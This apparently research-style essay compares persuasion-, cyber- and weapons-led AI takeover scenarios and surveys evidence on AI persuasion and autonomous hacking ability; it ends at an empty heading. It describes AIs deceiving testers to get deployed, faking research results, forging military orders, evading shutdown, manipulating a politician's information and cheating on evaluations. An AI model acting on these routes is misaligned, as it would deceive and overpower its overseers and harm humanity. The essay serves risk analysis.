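# Persuasion-led, cyber-led and weapons-led AI takeover scenarios compared

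## The three routes and how to compare them

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most people who worry about this have in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The usual account does not involve malice. Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) retells the standard example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser. In it, an advanced AI instructed to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paper-clip factories, and people lose everything because they are in the way.

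An AI system with an unwelcome goal still has to gain power, and it might do so in broadly three ways. In a persuasion-led takeover, the decisive step is people choosing to give power to the AI or its allies, because they found an argument convincing, trusted the AI, or fell for a deception or an emotional appeal. In a cyber-led takeover, the decisive step is unauthorised control or disruption of computer systems. In a weapons-led takeover, it is physical force or the threat of it, whether the weapons are biological, nuclear, robotic or something else. This report classifies scenarios by their decisive step because most published ones involve more than one kind of action.

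### Crucial capabilities

The three routes closely match a list by Sotala in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. Earlier writers, including Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, mostly argued that an artificial general intelligence could become superintelligent, and that a superintelligence could take over the world. Sotala thought this overlooked the fact that superintelligence matters to the argument only because it brings the abilities a takeover requires. An AI with those abilities would be just as dangerous even if it were mediocre at everything else.

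Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and discusses three of them, social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though others no doubt exist. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Sotala book chapter on which the summary is based, argues that they could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow, specialised AI to superintelligence. A takeover therefore wouldn't require an AI that is superintelligent across the board, which answers the common objection that no such AI could exist because intelligence has many dimensions.

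According to Sotala, how capable an AI must be to pose a threat depends on the defences it faces. For example, the skill in biological warfare needed to endanger a society depends on how well that society can defend itself against disease. In some positions an AI would need no special skill, since whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. Each route therefore has a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it would work against the defences of the time, and this threshold changes as those defences change.

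Sotala also distinguishes two levels of success. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. Sotala's "major strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, where catastrophic means serious harm on a global scale and ten million deaths or more. An AI with a rival may have reason to act before it can achieve domination. If two AIs could each get there with enough preparation, every month of waiting raises the odds that the other moves first, so each does best to act when its own chance of success is highest, even if that chance is low. One of Sotala's sketches, "The wars of the desperate AIs", describes many half-capable systems that attack for this reason and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

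The routes probably differ in how much harm they cause and how much control they give the AI. An AI could use a pathogen or a hijacked network to kill or disrupt on an enormous scale without gaining control over anyone. Persuasion transfers control directly and might not hurt anyone in the process.

### A scenario for each route

In Sotala's example of a persuasion-led takeover, "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google starts to take advice on product launches and strategy from an AI. The advice is good, and Google grows more powerful. The AI nudges the company towards increasingly questionable ways of gaining power, and by then Google is too strong for society to stop. The AI also writes code that people find hard to understand, which quietly sabotages rival AI projects until Google is the dominant world power. All this happens without anyone releasing the AI from confinement. Elsewhere Sotala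 describes how such a system could officially be an adviser but in practice be the boss, because its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk a job by going against it.

The best-known cyber-led scenario comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported that Amodei warned in September that a more capable version of that group could seize computers across the internet within six to twelve months. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, writes that attacks on electrical grids, water, transport and financial institutions might follow. For scale, Ortutay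 cites the faulty software update of 2024, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world with no attacker involved.

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that security experts doubted the scenario was feasible. Even if it were feasible, it would not amount to a takeover. Amodei put the damage at billions of dollars, with worse to come if AI grew more powerful without guardrails. That would be a disaster, but it falls well short of Sotala's major strategic advantage, let alone domination. A cyber-led takeover requires the AI to go from controlling the world's computers to ruling the people who own them, and the scenario doesn't include that step.

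The classic weapons-led story is Bostrom's. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that writes about AI risk, retells it briefly. Researchers build an AI that can improve itself and test it in isolation. The AI behaves well in every test because it needs people to deploy it, so the researchers find nothing wrong and connect it to the internet. The economy booms and the researchers become famous. Then everybody dies from a biological or chemical weapon that the AI has made in secret.

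### The removal test

Bostrom's AI deceives people throughout that last story, but the story is weapons-led because without the weapon, the AI would only be a popular product with a secret. The same test works for other stories: remove one of the AI's capabilities, leave the others, and see whether the plan still works. In Sotala's Google story, the plan fails without the AI's advice, whereas without the sabotage, rivals have a better chance of catching up but Google may well stay too strong to stop.

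A scenario that thoroughly mixes the three routes is harder to classify. Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* describes a fictional AI named U3, which first plants malware throughout its developer's data centres and fakes the results of research that might have exposed it. Copies of U3 spread to foreign intelligence services and to hidden computers around the world. Shell companies hire laboratory workers who believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease but are building a bioweapon. U3 forges messages that convince the United States that China will soon invade Taiwan, and that lead China to expect an American strike on its AI supply chains. It then sends an American ship a fake order with valid authentication codes, and the ship strikes first. Two weeks into the war, U3 releases its pathogens. After a fifth of humanity has died, it offers vaccines and resistant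 crops to any government that surrenders. Russia accepts, while the United States and China fight on and lose.

Without persuasion and deception, U3 would not get its war between the great powers, but Clymer treats that war as a precaution, since U3 expects to win without it. Losing its human workforce would be more serious, because people in the story still outnumber robots by a million to one. But the laboratory staff joined for a job at an exciting startup, and many of the later recruits joined because they wanted to live, so neither group had to believe that U3 should rule.

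Without the bioweapon, U3 would have a great many computers, two battered militaries and no way to make any government surrender. The plan would also fail without hacking, and much earlier, because U3 could no longer hide from its developer or command the computing power it needs. Since U3 needs both capabilities, the classification depends on the definition of a route. Hacking puts U3 in a strong position but doesn't let it rule anyone. Humans lose the ability to refuse when the pathogens are released, so the scenario is weapons-led, with a long cyber opening.

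Clymer writes that U3 did not choose persuasion because it "can't wait for human decisions." Heads of state would take too long to put it into their militaries, and chief executives would take too long to build the economy around it, while rival AIs were getting stronger by the day.

The test does not always give a clear answer. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, summarises the story of Sable, an AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable smuggles copies of itself out and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, then pursues its goals with robots and nanotechnology in a way that leaves the Earth uninhabitable. Sable needs both the virus and people's trust to get those resources. A reasonable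 way to classify such cases is by what people believed when they gave in. The governments in Clymer's story know who is killing their citizens and yield to a threat, so the decisive step is force. Sable's victims are deceived into thinking they are getting help, so the decisive step is persuasion, even though the tool was a pathogen.

### Two things that look like takeover

When people use AI as a tool to seize power, the AI is doing what it was told, so this is a different danger from an AI takeover. The Windows on Theory essay treats it as a separate family of bad outcomes and warns in particular about governments staffed by AI systems that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after political opponents. The weapons scenarios in the news are often of this kind too. Claims Journal reported that the research organisation RAND outlined an attack with novel pathogens,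 but with humans overseeing it and carrying it out.

The difference matters because the remedies can conflict. Restricting the strongest models to a few trusted parties keeps them away from terrorists but also gives those parties a large advantage over everyone else. The essay describes this as a tension between control and distribution, and argues that neither extreme is likely to end well.

When an AI gains power through persuasion, it is hard to tell whether a takeover has happened. The executives in Sotala's Google story presumably think they are the ones winning. It is a takeover if the AI's goals would prevail if it and its human allies disagreed.

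Humanity could also lose its influence without any person or AI planning it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, a sudden catastrophe caused by an extremely powerful AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions build up and interact until institutions, markets and social trust can no longer withstand them. In what Sotala calls "the gradual takeover", companies and governments hand one function after another to AI because it benefits them, until AI makes all the decisions. This is not a takeover in the narrower sense, since no AI set out to bring it about. The essay's author has a similar catch-all category, the "hot mess", and guesses that if AI turns out badly, this is how it will happen.

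A slow takeover by persuasion and an unplanned drift could look nearly identical, because in both cases people willingly give up control. Backsliding, in which people who hold office gradually dismantle the checks on their own power, can look somewhat similar. The difference between takeover and drift would show once somebody resisted, because an AI with a plan could look for a way around each new safeguard. Drift involves no such planning, although the commercial pressure behind it may be just as persistent.

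### Do the scenarios skip the hard parts?

Many people find the arguments for these scenarios unconvincing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher quoted in Claims Journal, calls them "sci-fi" and suspects that AI companies like them because they help with recruiting. The arguments could be sound even if he is right about the companies' motives. A stronger objection is that the scenarios dismiss practical obstacles too easily.

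A reader's comment under the 80,000 Hours article makes a good case that fast scenarios assume something close to omniscience. In these scenarios, everyone dies at once, with no explanation of how, though no plan in history has worked that perfectly and no AI could have practised subjugating humanity beforehand. Slow scenarios leave time for other AIs with other goals to appear and interfere. Once people discover the AI, it faces a conventional war against the entire planet while depending on electricity, which its enemies can live without. Building physical things also takes time. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and more intelligence would have removed only some of that delay. Persuasion faces different obstacles. History's great persuaders had physical presence and a record of accomplishments, and whether text and video could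 command the same loyalty is an open question.

Clymer partly agrees, and interrupts the story to admit to being 22, having done no serious biology since high school, and making guesses that are "probably wildly off". Clymer continues because the alternative, saying that a superintelligence would think of something, also seemed unsatisfying.

The usual reply is that no single story has to be likely. 80,000 Hours compares the problem to nuclear weapons in 1945, when anyone who tried to predict exactly how the danger would play out would almost certainly have been wrong, but would still have been right to worry. Sotala explains that each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, because all the details must happen (a conjunction), whereas each added path raises the overall risk, because any one path would be enough (a disjunction). As an invented example, if three independent routes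 each had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

This answers the complaint that takeover stories are too specific, but it does much less to address obstacles that all the routes share. Every route requires a misaligned AI that is capable enough to try and that escapes correction for long enough. If the chance of that were one in five, and the 5 per cent figures applied only when it happened, the total would drop to about 3 per cent, and no number of additional routes could lift it above 20 per cent. Rival AIs and the need for electricity also hinder every route, so the routes are not really independent. The reply therefore works best against obstacles peculiar to one route, such as slow laboratory work or voters who are hard to persuade, and anyone who uses it needs to say which obstacles those are.

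### What earlier comparisons left out

Little of the existing work compares these routes. The 80,000 Hours article lists seven techniques by which an AI might gain power: hacking, getting money, persuading or coercing individuals, gaining broader social influence, developing new technology, improving its own capabilities, and acquiring the means of destruction. It notes that skill at deceiving people would make the other techniques easier and that it is hard to tell which ones an AI would use, but it does not compare them.

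It also points to a collection of takeover stories by Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin, which is probably the most careful comparison of its kind. Clarke and Martin sorted seven prominent scenarios by three main variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI takes over or many, and what misaligned goals the AIs pursue. They also considered, among other things, how strongly competition pushes people to deploy risky systems and when the outcome becomes irreversible. How the AI takes power was not one of their variables, so an AI that talks its way into government and one that releases a plague could share a row in their table. They also define takeover broadly, to include any future in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions, so some of their scenarios have no single moment when AI seizes power.

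*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) comes closer to comparing routes. Chin describes six risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental harm; geopolitical conflict) on seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether humans or AIs cause it, and whether one agent or several are involved. Chin then maps the steps from hazard to harm for each risk. Persuasion is not one of the six, although Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Chin included the first three risks because leading AI developers already test for them, so persuasion's absence may partly reflect what those companies measure.

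Chin equates takeover with sudden loss of control caused by one competent AI, and the example chain runs through bioweapons and drones to extinction. Chin describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and the product of many agents. A persuasion-led takeover would roughly be a single AI winning people over slowly and on purpose, which fits neither description. Chin acknowledges other limits: the chains are single examples, and the model gives no probabilities or severities.

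Surveys can also blur the routes by grouping them together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, uses a category called "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" that covers persuasion, weapons development, cyber offence and several other abilities. Readers cannot tell from a score for that category which of these abilities the experts had in mind.

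Comparing the routes themselves requires six other criteria. Capability is what the AI must be able to do, and how well, to beat the defences of the time. Human cooperation covers how many people have to help, whether they know what they are helping with, and whether the plan would still work if they stopped. Speed is the time between the first hostile step and the point when people can no longer prevent the outcome, which is different from the speed of AI progress that Clarke and Martin had in mind. Visibility covers both detection (noticing that something hostile is happening) and attribution (establishing who or what is responsible). Resistance is how many people and institutions push back, and how hard, once they see what is happening. Reversibility is how far and how fast people and institutions could undo the loss of power afterwards, and what they would lose in the process.

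## How persuasive AI is, and what separates persuasion from power

Researchers can measure persuasive ability fairly directly by having an AI and a person argue the same case to different strangers, then comparing how much the strangers' views change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this with unusually skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team preregistered all four, committing to its methods before collecting any data.

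In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
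|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters did better individually than the AI did on average.

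In the fourth experiment, participants talked to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p.

### Where the advantage comes from

Forty-three of the debaters returned for another round after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points.

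Without that handicap, the AI sent 294 words per message in under a second, while a human debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The handicap cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely. After accounting for it, the researchers detected no further difference between AI and human persuaders.

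So the AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. Nothing in the result suggests that it had found a psychological weakness that champion debaters had missed. This explanation is uncertain, because the handicap changed length and speed together and the finding about claims is a correlation. A long list of claims might persuade people because one of them happens to suit the listener, or because a long list looks like a strong case.

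The tie is reassuring about takeover scenarios in one way, because an AI that had to talk to a minister at the pace of ordinary speech might lose most of its advantage. It is also worrying, because even the slowed-down AI matched some of the world's best debaters, who had trained against it, and its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allow.

Developers can also make a model more persuasive on purpose. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in experiments with 76,977 participants. Additional training to persuade made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompting made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them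 less accurate.

Listeners seem to be bad at noticing false claims. In the experiments against experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with Americans who were unsure about it. The models could both raise and lower belief, and arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. However, later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and instructing a model to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

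### Why so little of this is visible outside the laboratory

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI probably isn't changing a lot of minds, though we should expect it to be if it can out-persuade professionals. Linch sorts persuasive ability into four rough tiers: the median human, the median professional doing their own job, the best humans (such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion), and superhuman persuasion. Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the median human and the median professional.

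Linch accepts the experimental results but puts more weight on how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved elsewhere. The guess also covers building relationships, holding attention, deceiving people and even inventing ideologies, and a 14-minute text debate about a policy tests very little of that.

Experiments could also underestimate how persuasive AI is, because ethical rules limit what researchers let it do. Linch describes a study in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98 per cent of real users, whereas hired raters had put the same model's written arguments at around the 78th percentile. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Linch considers this more realistic than an experiment bound by ethical rules, since an AI seeking power would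 lie too. However, people who post on that forum have asked to be persuaded, unlike most voters.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found very few. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7 per cent of them replied, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those kept talking for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting a million voters would produce at most 3,400 long conversations. Tadepalli notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, since an advertisement is not a conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

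Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Simon cites an estimate that chatbots cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But a lower cost per voter doesn't help much if most people won't talk to the chatbot, and Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the same research found that traditional methods currently scale better.

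Together, the two bodies of evidence suggest that current AI is very persuasive to people who are already listening, as participants in the experiments were paid to do.

That limits a political campaign more than it limits an AI that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a misaligned assistant would have their attention from the start.

### From a changed opinion to power

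Even with a willing audience, several steps separate persuading people from ruling them. Someone's opinion has to change, the change has to last, and the person has to act on it despite the risk or sacrifice involved. Enough people then have to act together, their action has to give somebody control of an office or a resource, and that person has to obey the AI when it matters.

There is solid evidence that AI can change opinions, at least in text conversations, though the size of the change depends on the subject. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. AI produced much larger shifts, of around 13 points, on British policies, and this difference fits Simon's point about settled views.

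Most of the change fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. However, participants had mostly had one short conversation on each issue, and it is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

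Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Packing a conversation with facts, for example, was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, although it still raised the share who did.

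The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI seeking power might therefore do better to organise people who half agree with it than to convert its opponents. But a signature or a few pence for charity is a small commitment, and we can't tell from these results whether an AI could persuade an engineer to hide a server from their employer.

There is even less evidence about coordinated action. In the conspiracy experiments, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Those the AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory wrote noticeably more accurate posts, but those it had talked into one hardly changed what they wrote, so the false belief did not readily spread. An AI could do the coordinating itself, by introducing discontented people who would never otherwise have met and giving each a task, but no experiment described here tests that.

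These studies also don't test whether persuasion can win someone an office or a resource, or whether that person will stay obedient to the AI. The evidence on both points is historical and concerns human persuaders. A president who won office on an AI's advice may stop taking that advice once in command of an army, and the AI would then have helped someone else take power.

A chain like this can fail even if each step is fairly likely to work. If, for illustration, each of the six steps had a 50 per cent chance of working once the previous one had succeeded, the whole chain would work about 1.6 per cent of the time (0.5⁶).

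### Persuading millions slightly, or a few people a great deal

An AI could try to get through these steps in two different ways. One is to shift a large population slightly, for example to tip a close election. Current models may already be able to shift a person's view enough in a single conversation, so the obstacles are reaching enough people, making the effect last and competing with rival campaigns. Winning the election would also put a human in office, which helps the AI only if that person is its ally. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future and worries more about a steady erosion of trust in institutions. That could weaken resistance to a takeover, but it wouldn't by itself put an AI in charge.

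The other way is to influence a few powerful people very strongly. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that wants a busy politician to distrust a longtime adviser. After years of giving the politician excellent advice, the AI reports that the adviser is disloyal. The claim seems to have independent support: the chief of staff has noticed odd absences, a think-tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents are sending angry emails. Much of this apparent support comes from the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

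The AI in this story doesn't have to be brilliant in any single conversation, because it relies on its record of being right, its control over what the politician sees, and the time it would take to check everything. It might not have to lie much, since it could highlight some evidence and leave out the rest. The essay suggests only that an AI could get people to accept claims somewhat outside what they would normally believe, not that it could convince anyone of anything.

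The experiments are weak evidence about whether this would work, because their persuaders and listeners were strangers. Access, at least, looks achievable. In January 2026, the essay notes, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

However, failure would have worse consequences. An AI that fails to persuade a voter loses one vote, but a minister who catches it lying can have it switched off. Rasputin, for example, had great influence over the Russian tsar and tsarina, largely because they believed he could heal their sick son, but it ended when people he hadn't won over murdered him.

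### Would slightly superhuman persuasion be enough?

People mean different things by "superhuman persuasion". The weakest version is the skill of a great political leader, applied to millions of people individually and at once. A stronger version would work almost like hypnosis and get people to do things they would normally never do. In the strongest version, the right words could make anyone do anything. There is no good evidence that the two stronger versions are possible, and even human hypnosis seems to depend on a willing subject. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in a 2023 post quoted by Tadepalli that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, but he didn't say which version he meant.

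Some people who worry about takeover argue that human-level political skill would be enough. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all started without much power and ended up controlling states, so this level of skill can sometimes succeed. Twentieth-century dictators could also order the construction of almost any weapon or factory they wanted, which is roughly the power an AI would need to build machines that could replace its human helpers. The AI could gain that power without standing for office, by advising several ambitious people, dropping those who made no progress, and waiting for a crisis, as Lenin did for years.

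Backing several people would improve the odds. If each had the 1.6 per cent chance from the earlier example and their outcomes were independent, backing twenty would give the AI about a 27 per cent chance of at least one success. But the outcomes would not be independent, because a single exposed plot would put everyone else on guard.

The historical argument has other weaknesses. We remember the few who succeeded and forget the many equally ambitious people who failed, so it is hard to tell how much of their success was skill and how much was luck. All three leaders also relied on armed men at important moments, which makes them poor examples of what persuasion can do by itself. They do show that persuasion can get other people to use force on someone's behalf. I think that is reason to take the argument seriously, but it doesn't show that an AI could do the same reliably.

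Opponents reply that societies adapt. People become suspicious when strange things happen, and rivals copy whatever works, whereas a computer with a security flaw stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it. There are already some signs of this resistance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to judge political outreach by either a human campaigner or a chatbot. People found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and it lowered their trust in the organisation behind it. They reacted similarly to outreach that openly aimed to persuade them.

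This kind of resistance depends on people recognising what is happening, and an adviser that is helpful nearly all the time gives them little reason to resist. Competition may not protect them either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides of a contest use the same AI, its suppliers could gain power, since they decide what it will and won't argue for. If the AI were misaligned, both sides would be taking advice from the same adversary.

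Another objection is that evolution may have already brought humans close to the limit of persuasion and made them good at ignoring speakers they have no reason to trust. They have been trying to persuade one another for as long as they have had language, and their survival often depended on it. The tie between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters fits the idea of a limit, since the AI had no advantage once it could write no more than they could. But humans did not evolve to deal with an opponent that can produce 294 relevant words in under a second.

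The evidence for inbuilt distrust is weaker. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI saw little point in trying to change its mind, so they argued back less and were persuaded more. People may be more guarded about politics than about exercise. Even so, distrust of unknown speakers would mostly protect them from unsolicited messages, rather than from an assistant they have relied on for years.

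The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to persuade them. The assistant would block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that new technologies have always produced countermeasures, and that AI breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs this argument from a podcast interview.

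This defence could work well against large numbers of chatbots contacting strangers. It works much less well when the persuader is the person's own assistant. A second AI would help only if it wanted to expose the first and had the relevant information, and the person would still have to decide which one to believe. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that a politician who sees two trusted AIs disagree might become more careful, but might also dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake or side with whichever AI they prefer. Politicians who stop to check everything would also work more slowly than rivals who don't, so they would face constant pressure to go back to trusting the AI.

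## Hacking and weapons capability, and which route opens first

Persuasion is the easiest of the three routes to study in an experiment, but it may not be the first to work. Comparing it with hacking and weapons requires separating three levels of ability. At the first, AI helps a person carry out a task. At the second, AI carries out the whole task by itself. At the third, carrying out the task is enough to gain power despite the defences of the time. Sotala's capability threshold refers to this third level.

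The gaps between these levels can be wide. A chatbot that drafts a canvasser's script is at the first level and one that holds the conversation itself is at the second, but neither puts anyone in office. A route can also be ahead at one level and behind at another, so which route opens first may depend on the level.

### Hacking: from helper to independent attacker

Hackers already get a lot of help from AI. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

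In March 2026, a group of researchers set a demanding standard for the second level. They defined a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, as an AI system that can start and sustain attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or longer without human supervision. It must perform at least as well as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend. This is roughly the level of a sophisticated criminal group, and it is the middle of a five-level scale from RAND. The scale runs from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a leading state that puts 1,000 people and $1 billion into a single operation.

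The definition of a HACCA requires it to break into systems and also to keep itself running by acquiring computers and money, coordinating its copies, evading shutdown and adapting as defenders respond. A misaligned AI would need the same abilities after escaping from its developer, so this standard is more relevant to takeover than a test of hacking skill.

To estimate when such a system might exist, the researchers used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it can complete with a given reliability, here 50 per cent. They set the target at a month of work, or about 192 hours, and extrapolated from two sets of measurements:

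- METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found that the best model of December 2025 could complete software tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes, and that this figure doubled about every seven months. Reaching 192 hours would take log₂(192/6.57), or about 4.9, doublings, which leads to late 2028.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had measured 1 hour and 20 minutes on hacking tasks, probably around the middle of 2025, with a doubling time of about eight months. That requires about 7.2 doublings and leads to the spring of 2030.

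The researchers called this extrapolation naive. It assumes that both trends continue and that the test tasks resemble a real campaign, but the tests leave out abilities such as staying hidden for months from an opponent who adapts. A HACCA would need all its abilities at once, so its arrival would depend on the ability that improves most slowly.

If a campaign takes six months of work rather than one month, the estimate moves to between 2030 and early 2032. A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for any step that an attacker can try only once. The same model's software horizon was 6 hours and 34 minutes at 50 per cent reliability, but only 55 minutes at 80 per cent. But many steps in an attack can be repeated with little effort until one attempt works, so a model might be dangerous well before it is reliable.

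Progress has since been faster than the estimate assumed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for hacking tasks at 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat that trend. AISI also calculated from METR's results that time horizons on software tasks were doubling every 4.2 months.

Redoing the naive calculation with these figures gives late summer 2027 for software and spring 2028 for hacking. This keeps all the old assumptions and adds another, that the faster doubling times, measured at 80 per cent reliability, also apply to starting points measured at 50 per cent. The exact dates are therefore unreliable, but the original estimate now looks too late.

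This kind of test is also nearly too easy to measure the best models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a cap on how much text it could process. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so high scores should be read with some caution.

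### What the hardest test shows

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company with stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. The models were told to gain administrative control of the systems used for research, but not how to do it. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

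They were also cheap to run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the lower price, an attacker with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 attempts.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a customer using the public versions should not get the same results. However, anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

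The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Zero Energy had no security team looking for intruders, which matters more for takeover than for crime. A thief may only have to get in and out once, but an AI trying to keep control of computers has to survive while people try to find and remove it.

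So current AI has reached the second level for attacks that last hours or days on a network with no active defenders. Nobody has shown that it meets the HACCA standard. Even so, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, treats the advance as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risks.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

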